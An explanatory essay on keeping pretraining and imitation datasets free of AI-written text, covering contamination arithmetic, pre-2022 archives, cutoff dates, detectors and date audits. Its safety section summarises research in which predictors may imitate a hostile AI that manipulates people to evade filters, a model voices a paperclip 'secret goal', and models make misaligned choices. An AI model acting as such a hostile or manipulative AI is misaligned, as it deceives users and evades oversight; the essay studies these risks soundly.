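# Keeping imitation data human: pre-2022 text archives and AI-text detection

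## Why an imitation dataset is kept human, and how AI text enters it

An imitation learner is a system trained to reproduce the behaviour in its training examples. Language models are the most familiar kind. In pretraining, the first phase of their training, they learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people had written almost all the fluent prose that such a body of text could contain. Since then, language models have written or revised a growing share of what appears online, so anyone who collects new text also collects some AI text. AI-written or AI-edited text in data meant to be human-written is called contamination.

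Builders of human-only datasets have two main ways to filter out AI text. They can keep only text collected before ChatGPT, or they can screen newer text using detectors (programs that judge from the text alone whether an AI wrote it) and watermarks (statistical patterns that some AI systems put into their output). Both methods discard human text and let some AI text through, so whether they are worth using depends on what the builder wants human data for.

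### The target is a mixture

Training pushes a learner towards the distribution of behaviour that its data represent. This distribution is the imitation target. If AI text makes up a share *c* of the data, then

target = (1 − *c*) × human text + *c* × AI text

A next-word predictor scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, and AI sentences count as much toward the score as human ones. If a tenth of the data is AI text (*c* = 0.1), a predictor that fitted the data perfectly would write like an AI about one time in ten.

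That is an average over everything the learner might write, but people use a learner by giving it a prompt. Suppose AI wrote 100,000 of a million documents (*c* = 0.1). If 100,000 of the documents are product comparisons and AI wrote 60,000 of those, the other 900,000 contain 40,000 AI texts, or 4.4%. An auditor who samples the whole collection at random correctly reports 10% contamination, but a learner prompted for a product comparison is imitating text that is 60% AI-written.

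In general, the odds that a text on a given prompt is AI rather than human are the overall odds multiplied by how many times more common that kind of text is among AI texts than among human ones. In the example, the overall odds are 1 to 9, and product comparisons are 60% of the AI texts and 4.4% of the human texts. They are therefore 13.5 times more common among the AI texts, so the odds that a product comparison is AI are 13.5 ÷ 9, or 1.5 to 1.

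An overall average can hide large differences in the share of AI text between sets of pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer from retrieved web pages, found that 42.7% of the references for its prompts were AI-generated as of June 2026. That figure applies only to its set of prompts, not to the web as a whole or to any training set.

### Predicting an AI author

One reason to keep AI text out of an imitation dataset is safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of whatever its data-collection procedure would record. It calls that procedure a "camera": people write online about some of what happens in the world, a crawler scrapes part of that writing, and filters remove some of what was scraped. On this view, a prompt is evidence, and the model continues it with the text that would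 most probably have followed in the data. If the collected data includes AI text, the model may be predicting what an AI would write.

Hubinger and colleagues think a model can fairly safely predict text written only by humans, even rare or unusual ones. They don't think the same of AI text, especially text from future AI systems whose aims nobody has checked. They expect the problem to grow for two reasons. As more AI text appears online, any given article is more likely to have an AI author. And as AI systems improve, asking the model for unusually good output makes it more likely to predict what an AI would write. They give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 was best explained by two exceptional human players but by 2022 almost certainly came from a computer.

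Both reasons fit the odds rule. More AI text raises *c*, and better AI raises the ratio. Say that AI texts reach some standard of quality 50 times as often as human texts do. With *c* = 0.1, a prompt that calls for that standard has a target that is about 85% AI. Halving the contamination to 5% only brings this down to about 72%, and to get it down to 10% a filter would have to leave *c* at roughly 0.2%. (The figure of 50 is invented, but any large ratio behaves in this way.)

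Hubinger and colleagues offer only slight evidence from a real model, so their argument rests mostly on its reasoning. In one sample, they gave an old model, a version of GPT-3.5, the heading "The future of AI", let it write a short article, and then had it complete a sentence about who had written the article. The model completed it with "an AI writer". They take this to imply that, at least by the end of the sample, the model put most of its probability on an AI author. But they note that OpenAI had already tuned the model to follow instructions, which might have biased it towards calling itself an AI. They also report that the model gave the name "Sophia" when they asked for the author at the start of the text, and that they got different outputs when they returned to the samples later.

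A predictor could also imitate a hostile AI without any examples of one in its training data. Suppose someone asks a very capable predictor for a full solution to a research problem that people are unlikely to solve soon. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the most probable origin of such a document may be a hostile AI that published it to manipulate its readers, and that the predictor would then produce its best guess at what that AI would write. This can happen as long as the predictor gives some probability to such an AI existing.

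This means that a clean dataset is not sufficient, and Hubinger and colleagues say as much when they consider removing AI text as a remedy. The hope is that the model learns that its camera never records AI output, even though AIs exist in the world. They see three problems with it:

- If any AI text slips through, "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data, and the model becomes very unlikely to learn it.
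- Nobody understands well how models generalise the details of a collection procedure.
- A hostile AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants, and their text would pass the filter. They call this perhaps the most fatal of the three.

They also consider training only on text from the past, so that the model predicts text from a time when a powerful AI was less likely to exist. This leaves less training data and fewer useful things to ask for. They also discuss never prompting for work beyond what a human would be likely to produce.

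No filter will keep out all AI text. Still, having less of it in the data seems to make a model less likely to predict what an AI would write when given an ordinary prompt. For extraordinary prompts, the filter may do little, and restraint in what one asks for probably helps more.

### How AI text gets in

Most contamination arrives unintentionally, through the web crawl. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a disclosure from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, about the data for its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek said it trained the model on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But it found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and said its own model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek had a motive to call this accidental, since press reports had suggested that OpenAI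 researchers suspected it of training on their models' outputs. Still, web crawls pick up AI text whether or not DeepSeek's account is honest. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the firm's researchers acknowledged to referees that the base model, like most others, will have taken in whatever AI text was already on the web.

AI text can also enter through shared datasets. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collected cases of language models that misidentified themselves. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, directed a user to a link for OpenAI developers, which iFlytek attributed to a common dataset that contained such links. Wrong names are easy to notice, but they are weak evidence of contamination because models make things up, and AI text without a name in it leaves no such trace.

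Some of the usual quality filters may favour AI text rather than remove it. Many developers score web pages with a classifier trained to recognise "educational" text, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) showed that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass it into the pretraining data. Language models rephrase in that style cheaply and in bulk. Other filters do target machine text, but often for reasons other than keeping the data human. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes removing "batched auto-generated and templated content" from web data to lower the risk of model collapse, the degeneration of models that train on model output. Such a filter presumably lets through a single forum answer that someone pasted from a chatbot.

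### Objection: human text is full of things nobody wants imitated

People write fraud, abuse and propaganda, as well as fiction about murderous machines. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretrained models as able to simulate all the characters in their training text, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. When Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about its "secret goal", the model completed it with making paperclips, a stock motif in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that later training rewarded that goal. They also cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o, which found an internal feature that drives misbehaviour and is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

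In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text, varying only the material about AI systems. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with one well-behaved and one misaligned option.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
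| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% synthetic text on well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the main questions but not the held-out ones, so the last column is more convincing. The filter removed text *about* AI regardless of who wrote it, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of unwanted AI-written text. It does show that adding a small amount of chosen AI text can improve a model's answers more than removing a large amount of mostly human text.

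This rules out one reason for keeping a dataset human, the belief that human data alone produce a well-behaved model. Human data are still needed for a faithful copy, since someone who wants to simulate survey respondents or study how people argue needs the unpleasant people in their true proportion. Hubinger and colleagues' comparison also still holds, because they claim only that human authors are fairly safe compared with AI ones. But a developer who ultimately wants an AI assistant wants a model of an AI character, and may do better to write a good one into the data than to keep all AI text out.

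### Objection: developers add synthetic text because it helps

The usual method is to have a model rephrase human documents. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) looked for the mixture of human and synthetic text that gave the lowest prediction error on its evaluation sets. For high-quality rephrasings, the best share of synthetic text was about 30% at every scale tested. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and data grew. For invented textbook prose, it was often below 5% in the smaller set-ups. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also found that a mixture worked best, with about 12.5% synthetic text for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. It tested no share above 25% on the larger model, so the best share could be higher. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter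 model trained on its rephrased text beat 8-billion-parameter baselines, but this is a data-curation company's own result, and the competing datasets it names are also synthetic.

Warnings of model collapse are not conclusive. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, but also a reply that many such scenarios are unrealistic.

So if the goal is a more capable model, there is little reason to exclude all AI text. The objection to excluding it also applies, in part, when the goal is faithful imitation. In *Continually self-improving AI*, more synthetic text steadily improved prediction on OpenWebText2 and LAMBADA, two test sets older than ChatGPT. The mixture formula describes the target a learner approaches, but a learner with limited human data falls short of it. Rephrasings give the learner more practice on the same material, which can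 bring it closer to human text even though they move the target away from it. But these tests measure only how well a model predicts human text, which is not the same as writing like a human.

The objection does not answer the case against AI text that nobody chose to include. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the experimenters mix a real stream and a synthetic stream of training data at a fraction they set. They know which model wrote the rephrasings, and they can set the synthetic fraction to zero. The builder of a contaminated dataset has no such control over *c* and does not know which models wrote the AI text.

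The choice of model may matter in ways that reading the text won't reveal. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase texts without changing their content, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. Researchers dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such effects, in its title, to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The usual experiments also train the second model only on the first one's output, which is very different from making that output 10% of the pretraining data.

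### Three meanings of "human text"

Even builders who want human text may not all want the same thing. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a dataset of filtered web text, defines high quality as "human-written, continuous English text" from a page's main content, and doesn't say whether a blog post that its author ran through a chatbot would count. The phrase can mean at least three things:

- **Machine-free:** no machine wrote or revised any of the text.
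- **Person-composed:** a person worked out what to say and drafted it, and an AI may have edited the wording.
- **Uninfluenced:** AI has not touched the writer's own style, so there are no habits picked up from reading or using chatbots.

A date can test all three if it is genuine. Text written before people had capable language models can't have been edited by one, and its writer couldn't have picked up habits from a chatbot. But a date can't identify the newer texts that would also qualify, so a cutoff excludes them too.

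A detector can test whether text is machine-free, but it makes errors. *RAG Collapse* notes that detectors can accurately tell purely AI-generated text from human text, but that adversarial attacks and unfamiliar models easily fool them, and that their performance on AI text edited by a person is less well studied. Testing whether text is person-composed is harder, because the finished wording doesn't show who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. That standard may also be wrong for some builders, because if Gisler and colleagues' result holds up, an AI edit that keeps every point the author made can still carry the editing model's preferences into the data. Detectors also can't test for AI influence on a person's style. If someone has come to write like a chatbot, flagging their text as AI-generated would be wrong, but passing it would let the chatbot's style into the dataset.

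## Choosing a cutoff date: the low-background steel argument

People who argue for a date filter often compare old text to old steel. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and later nuclear tests spread more radioactive particles through the air. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so traces of those particles ended up in the metal. According to Everything Everywhere's *Low Background Steel*, this made no difference to the vast majority of uses, but it affected instruments that detect extremely faint radiation, such as gamma-ray spectrometers and whole-body counters. Makers of these instruments looked for steel from before 1945, called low-background steel, which often came from sunken ships.

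The comparison with text appeared within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) traces one early version to the artist Kyle McDonald on 5 December. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of Cloudflare, set up the website lowbackgroundsteel.ai. That June, Rickard (2023) argued in *The Low-Background Steel of AI* that training data unmodified by AI would become increasingly hard to find, because models learn from the internet and their output is relatively undetectable. He added that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were already using language models to do them. Paying people for new material therefore doesn't guarantee that a person produced it.

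Rickard thought AI text might degrade later models or might give them better data. He asked whether spell-checkers and grammar assistants had made the latest models any worse.

Graham-Cumming announced his site in June 2025. Edwards (2025), in *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we’re hoarding pre-AI content*, quotes him as wanting to point to "sources of text, images and video" from before the explosion of AI content. The site lists collections that other people hold, including a Wikipedia dump from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's public-domain books, the Library of Congress photo archive, and GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of open-source software from February 2020. The collections end at very different dates. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 before GitHub took its snapshot, and the Wikipedia dump is also later than GPT-3. The catalogue is a good place to start, but a builder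 who uses it still has to choose a cutoff date, after which the archive admits no more text.

### Why wordfreq stopped

The catalogue also lists wordfreq, a software library that reports how often people use each word. It covers more than 40 languages and, according to 404 Media, draws on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit. Its data end in 2021, and in 2024 its creator, Robyn Speer, announced that there would be no more updates.

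Speer's first reason in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* is that AI text has polluted the web and skews word counts. Speer's example is "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that the word's overall frequency rose by an order of magnitude. Rare words are especially vulnerable. If a tenth of a collection is AI text, and the AI uses a word about 90 times as often as people do, the word's measured frequency rises tenfold even though people write as they did before. Kane's *Generative AI* (2025) raises the same problem for researchers who study culture through large bodies of text, since AI text isn't a record of what people are talking about.

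Speer also ended wordfreq because Twitter (now X) and Reddit had closed off data that used to be free, and because Speer no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI or be confused with it. So the end of wordfreq is only partly evidence about contamination. Speer doubts that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. That claim looks too strong for 2022, when AI text seems to have been a very small share of the web, but it's easier to defend for later years.

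### Four candidate dates

| Cutoff | Model text that could still get in | Time given up, compared with 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-2 (February 2019) | Only text from older and weaker systems | 3 years 9 months |
| Before GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-2 | 2 years 6 months |
| End of 2021 | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 11 months |
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-2, GPT-3 and the early GPT-3.5 series | None |

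A cutoff before GPT-2 suits a builder who needs to claim that the data contain no text from a capable language model. It is also the only cutoff that gives a model much chance of learning never to predict an AI, a hope that Hubinger and colleagues discuss. For most other purposes, it seems to discard too much text.

A cutoff before GPT-3 is harder to justify, because it gives up 19 more months of text than a cutoff at the end of 2021 to exclude what was probably a tiny amount of AI text. GPT-3 wrote much more fluently than GPT-2, and companies soon built copywriting tools on it, but OpenAI at first let only approved developers use the model and didn't drop the waiting list until November 2021.

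*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a cutoff at the end of 2021. The study estimates how many of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web crawls, contain AI-written or AI-edited text. It treats the 30 crawls from January 2019 to December 2021 as a control period with a negligible amount of such text. The control period ends there because the GPT-3.5 series entered circulation at the start of 2022.

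The argument for a cutoff of 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, is that AI text became common only after ChatGPT made it free and easy to produce. The Register (2025) compares that day with the first atomic test. Using this cutoff instead of the end of 2021 adds five Common Crawl snapshots. A typical crawl takes about two weeks, so a careful dataset builder would leave out any crawl still running on that date.

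Those 11 months would probably bring in very little AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026. They also estimate that it grew by 4.6 points a year from February 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. At those rates, the two periods account for about 21.7 points, which leaves almost nothing for the 14 months before February 2023.

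I wouldn't read this as proof that 2022 was clean, for two reasons:

- Their statistical model lets the detectors' error rates shift once, at the start of 2022. A small real increase in AI text that year could look like a change in detector error.
- Each crawl contains old pages as well as new ones. If a tenth of the pages were new, an increase of 0.2 points across the whole crawl would mean that about 2% of the new pages contained AI text.

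For many builders, the end of 2021 is the safer default because researchers have directly checked text from before that date. Someone who needs text about 2022 can probably extend the archive to ChatGPT's release without letting in much AI-generated text.

The cutoff can differ by source. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text rose by about 4.6 percentage points on .com sites between December 2021 and early 2024, but by less than one point on .edu and .gov sites. A builder could therefore admit university and government pages for a year or more after closing the archive to commercial sites.

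### How clean is text from before 2022?

In the most direct check, from the same study, Visokay and colleagues drew 670 pages at random from each of the 30 control crawls, 20,100 in all, and ran them through Pangram 4, a commercial detector. The detector flagged two pages, or about 1 in 10,000. With so few flags, the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 2,800.

That is the rate of flagged pages, and the detector may have missed others. If it catches a share *s* of the AI text in these crawls, then

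share of AI pages ≤ share of flagged pages ÷ *s*

Judging by Visokay and colleagues' figures, Pangram 4 catches about 87% of the AI text in RAID, a test set made largely with models from around 2023. It might do much worse on text from GPT-2 or GPT-3. The lower two rates in this table are hypothetical.

| Share of early AI text caught | AI pages, if both flags are correct | Upper limit, allowing for chance |
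|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.6% |

So the check is reassuring unless the detector misses nearly all text from early models. That could happen if Pangram's developers used old web pages as examples of human writing, as developers often do when training a detector, and some of those pages came from GPT-2. They would then have trained the detector to label such text as human.

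The other reason Visokay and colleagues give for a low figure is that few people used the early models. They acknowledge that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced some web text before 2022, but treat the amount as negligible. This is a cautious assumption for their purposes, since any AI text they overlook in the control crawls makes their later estimates too low. The same mistake would lead someone building a human-only archive to underestimate how much AI text it contains.

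Their statistical model gives higher figures for the early web, between 0.8% and 4.9% in 2019 depending on how well connected a site is. These figures are probably weak evidence of real AI text, because the first crawl dates from January 2019, before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and the researchers didn't fix the early share at zero. They gave the model a starting assumption of about 1% for a reference type of page, to allow for some uncertainty.

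Even a few early AI texts per 10,000 pages would matter little for most imitation learners. If 0.01% of the pages were AI-written and a prompt set a standard that AI texts met 50 times as often as human texts, only about 0.5% of the learner's target would be AI text. Early models generally wrote worse than people, so the share should be even lower for a demanding prompt. It might be higher for a prompt for low-quality marketing copy.

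### Machine text from before chatbots

Plenty of machine-generated text predates capable language models, and no cutoff in the table removes it. Machine translation is probably the largest source. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues examined sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The translations were poor enough to suggest that machines had produced them. In languages with little online text, such translations made up a large fraction of that text.

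News agencies and encyclopedias also published machine-written text before ChatGPT was released. The Associated Press began to automate company earnings stories in 2014, using software that inserts figures into prepared sentences. A program called Lsjbot generated millions of short articles for the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions of Wikipedia. Even a pre-ChatGPT copy of the Cebuano edition is mostly the work of a bot.

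The 20,100-page check doesn't rule out any of this. About two-fifths of the pages in these crawls have no English on them, so the sample presumably included many machine translations, yet Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the pages. That is reasonable for a detector built to find text from modern language models, but it means "1 in 10,000" can't be read as the share of text written by machines of any kind.

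Older machine text hardly matters for the safety argument, because the output of a translation program or a sentence template is unlikely to lead a model to predict a powerful AI author. But it is contamination if the builder wants a faithful copy of how people write, and it could be most of the data in a language with little text of its own. A builder can identify some of it by source. For instance, Wikipedia's edit histories show which accounts are bots. A sentence that appears in a dozen languages is also suspect.

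People wrote much of the text from this period for machines, too. In an online forum discussion about the end of wordfreq, voytec pointed out that people had long written web articles for Google's ranking software rather than for readers. Another commenter replied that people had still written most of that spam, so it was fine for counting words. Both are right, but a learner that imitates an archive ending in 2021 will also pick up the style of search-optimised blogs.

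### Where the analogy breaks down

Background radiation from human activity peaked in 1963 and fell after governments banned above-ground nuclear tests, as Glacial Errata recounts. New steel is now clean enough for some, but not all, of the instruments that once needed old steel. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* goes further and claims that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal anyway. By contrast, Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text was on about 24% of pages by August 2026 and that its share was growing faster than before. Unlike fallout, AI text also doesn't decay. Instrument makers could wait for new steel to get cleaner, but waiting only makes a text archive with a fixed cutoff more out of date.

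Fallout also reached practically all new steel, because every furnace drew on the same air. AI text contaminates documents individually, and by the same estimate about three-quarters of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained none. A date filter discards all of those pages, but a good enough detector could recover many of them, so screening newer text is worth considering. The steel comparison works better for a builder who wants text uninfluenced by AI, since anyone who reads online now takes in some AI prose, much as every furnace took in some fallout.

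Old steel and old text also differ in supply. Old steel gets used up, and it's valuable enough that in 2023 a ship faced accusations of looting British warships sunk in the Second World War. People can copy old text as often as they like, but a second copy of a page adds little for a learner, so distinct text is still scarce, and the cutoff fixes how much of it exists. Owners can also withdraw it. Reddit's archives were once public, and Speer says that Reddit now sells them at a price only OpenAI will pay. Builders who expect to need old text would do well to save copies while they can.

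For anyone auditing a dataset, the most important difference between steel and text is that steel can be tested directly. Its date was a convenient proxy for its radioactivity, which a buyer can measure with a radiation counter whatever the seller claims about its age. Text has no comparable test. In the 20,100-page check, an open detector from Pangram flagged 1,593 pages and the company's commercial detector flagged two, with no pages in common. The date is therefore most of the evidence for text, and a page written by ChatGPT with a false 2019 date will pass the filter.

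## Checking that text is as old as its date says

New text can get into an old archive without anyone lying about its date. Suppose a newspaper published a travel guide in 2019, and in 2024 an editor had a chatbot rewrite half of it but left the original date at the top. A cutoff based on that date would let in the chatbot's text, so the builder needs to know when the current wording was written.

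### Four dates for one page

| Date | Who sets it | How newer wording gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed date, such as a byline | The author or publisher | Someone edits the text and leaves the date alone, or types a false date |
| Metadata date | Publishing software or a cataloguer | The field records when the work or series first appeared |
| Search-engine date | The search engine, which infers it | The filter returns an old address, but the page there has changed |
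| Capture date | The archive that stored the copy | Only through an error in the archive's own records |

The capture date is the date an archive stored a copy of the text. It is the only one of the four dates that sets a latest possible date for the exact wording. If an archive stored a copy on 10 March 2021, the text in that copy existed by then. The text may be much older, but that doesn't matter for a cutoff.

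An old byline therefore doesn't show that the text in a late capture is equally old. If the earliest stored copy of the travel guide dates from 2024, someone could have rewritten any sentence in the previous five years, and nothing in the copy shows which sentences are original. The builder can look for a capture from before the cutoff and use that text instead. If no archive made one, the builder has to leave the guide out, even if a person wrote all of it.

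Metadata dates are also scarce. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Only about 10% to 15% of the pages in each snapshot had a publication date in their HTML, and Pew warns that these pages aren't a random subset of the web. A builder who filters on that field would lose about 85% to 90% of the pages, even if all the dates were right. Every page does have a capture date, because the crawler logs when it fetched the page.

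For a printed book, the year of printing can serve as the capture date, since nobody can revise the words on the paper afterwards. It doesn't date the digital text, though. If a language model transcribes or corrects the scan in 2025, the text in the resulting file dates from 2025.

### Date filters on web search

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a search engine's date filter works for collecting old pages. They studied its use in retrospective forecasting, in which researchers test a forecasting system on questions whose answers they already know. The test is fair only if the system sees nothing from after the question opened, and researchers often rely on date-filtered search to ensure that.

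El Lahib and colleagues took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored each page from 0 to 4 for how much information it contained from after that day.

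| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with usable results | 393 | 389 |
| Pages fetched | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that directly revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The figures for questions are high partly because a question counts even if only one page in a hundred is bad. For building a dataset, the share of bad pages matters more. It is about a third overall, but was between 46% and 48% for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% for 2025. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that older pages have had longer to pick up updates. If so, the filter does worst at the cutoffs that a human-only archive needs.

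These percentages don't carry over to the web in general, because the searches concerned unfolding events, and publishers update pages about those more than most. The scoring also has errors. The model gave the same score as human annotators on 76% of 134 test documents. The scoring covered only later information, so a page rewritten without adding any news would have counted as clean. The share of pages with later wording could therefore be higher than the share with later facts.

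Some of the leaks would pass a second check. One missile-tracking database first appeared in 2017 and had entries up to 2023. A 2016 article had no later information in its main text, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a December 2023 missile launch. Another page listed 2020 as its last update, but its text covered Finland joining NATO in 2023. A builder who downloaded that page and filtered by update date would have kept it.

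A few such pages improved a model's forecasts. On 93 yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.24 with clean pages, about what it would get by answering 50% every time. With an average of about five leaky pages per question, the error fell to 0.11. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped snapshots of the web instead of filtered search, but didn't test how well those work.

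### Catalogue dates and a model from 1913

Library catalogues can fail in a similar way to search engines, although they look more trustworthy. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text printed between 1700 and 1913. Their corpus has about 54 billion tokens, 97.7% of them from books that Harvard Library digitised. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details to keep modern text out of the training data.

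The finished model could still state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to probable sources in the corpus. Their filter used each source's primary date, which is the year of printing for a book but can be the starting year for a journal or other series. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882 and the *Journal of the House of Representatives* in 1789, so the filter accepted volumes from long after 1913 under those dates.

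Those volumes probably contain no AI text, but the same mistake in a newer collection would let in the 2024 issues of a magazine founded in 1995.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) ran into a related problem with a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from 1800 to 1918. One source was Wolne Lektury, an online library that classifies works by literary period. The classification is based on the original work, so recent translations of old books passed the filter.

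### Fixing the copy

An audit should begin with the capture date. The builder admits a document only if an archive stored that exact copy before the cutoff, and takes the text from the stored record. The version replayed in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, is less safe because it can combine parts captured at different times. For example, a box of related stories may be newer than the article beside it. For files that members of the public upload to an archive, only the upload date can serve as a capture date, because the publication date is whatever the uploader typed.

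Next, the builder makes later changes detectable by storing a hash of every record in a list called a manifest. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file gives a different hash. The builder then has an outside timestamping service sign the manifest's own hash together with the time. Anyone can later check whether the files have changed since the service signed.

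A signature made in 2026 proves that the files existed in 2026, but not that the archive captured them in 2021. To show that, an auditor needs evidence from 2021, such as checksums that the archive published then or a matching copy that another institution has held since. Anyone who collects text today can avoid this problem by getting it timestamped now.

Kocur froze 298,102 files on 3 August 2026 and released a manifest of them, which lets others reproduce the later steps. But the files had already been cleaned automatically, so anyone who wants to repeat the cleaning has to fetch the sources again. The cleaning dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, and with them 47% of all the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, which an auditor would search for to find text that is too new. It seems better to hash the raw records and search them before cleaning anything.

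### Searching for words that are too new

A document that mentions something from after the cutoff can't be as old as its date. Kocur searched for words such as "hitler" and "gestapo", for later years in phrases like "in the year 1936", and for modern publishing notices such as copyright lines. For a web archive that closes at the end of 2021, the search terms might include "ChatGPT" and the names of later products and events.

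Many of the obvious terms to search for give false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the Polish press of 1914. An encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289, and a 1908 article discussed a loan that would run until 1968. Similarly, an article from 2021 can mention the 2024 Olympics. Kocur therefore excluded a document on the basis of a strong term alone, but counted weaker terms only alongside other evidence, such as a modern spelling.

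The audit removed 3,733 documents, or about 2.5% of the corpus by size. Roughly 3,300 of them looked too new, and the rest were duplicates or empty files. So even with the search restricted to the right dates, about one document in 90 was suspicious. After the removal, the number of documents containing the word "hitler" fell from 331 to zero. This confirms that the filter ran, but it doesn't show whether late text without the listed words remains.

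Other checks found some of that text. Kocur looked up 3,978 scans from outside the Polish digital libraries in the Internet Archive's records. Thirteen came from its lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and the date field had flagged none of them. Library records later showed that at least 90, and possibly as many as 1,116, of the 2,714 documents from Wolne Lektury were from after 1918. Together they make up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, a small share only because the library supplied so little of it.

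### How much a random sample can show

Word searches find only the late documents that contain the words someone thought to search for. To estimate an upper limit on how many they missed, the builder can check a random sample of documents by hand, looking for facts from after each document's date and comparing the text with an independent early copy where one exists.

Suppose the builder checks 3,000 documents and finds none that are too new. If a share *p* of the collection were late, the chance of drawing 3,000 good documents in a row would be

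(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, and is lower still for any higher *p*. If the sample contains no late documents, the builder can therefore say with 95% confidence that the late share is below about 0.1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. A single late document among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

In a collection of ten million documents, 0.1% is still 10,000. The limit also assumes that the inspector recognises every late document. If the inspector catches only half of them, the limit rises to 0.2%. Someone who reads the text without looking for an earlier copy may catch far fewer, because a document lightly rewritten in 2024 might mention nothing from after 2021.

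An overall sample also gives little information about small sources. If Kocur had drawn 3,000 documents at random, only about 28 would have come from Wolne Lektury. Even if all 28 had been old enough, up to about 10% of that library's documents could have been late. Builders should sample each source separately, and take more from the kinds that have caused trouble, such as serials, translations and public uploads.

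### Testing the trained model

The last check is to train a model on the collection and test it on historical events. Luo and colleagues built a test from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They removed descriptions that contained a year and kept the 1,744 events that a modern model could date and explain. They then asked each historical model about every one of those events. The strict score required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed score required only the detail.

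| Model | Before its cutoff, strict / relaxed | After its cutoff, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6% / 20.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

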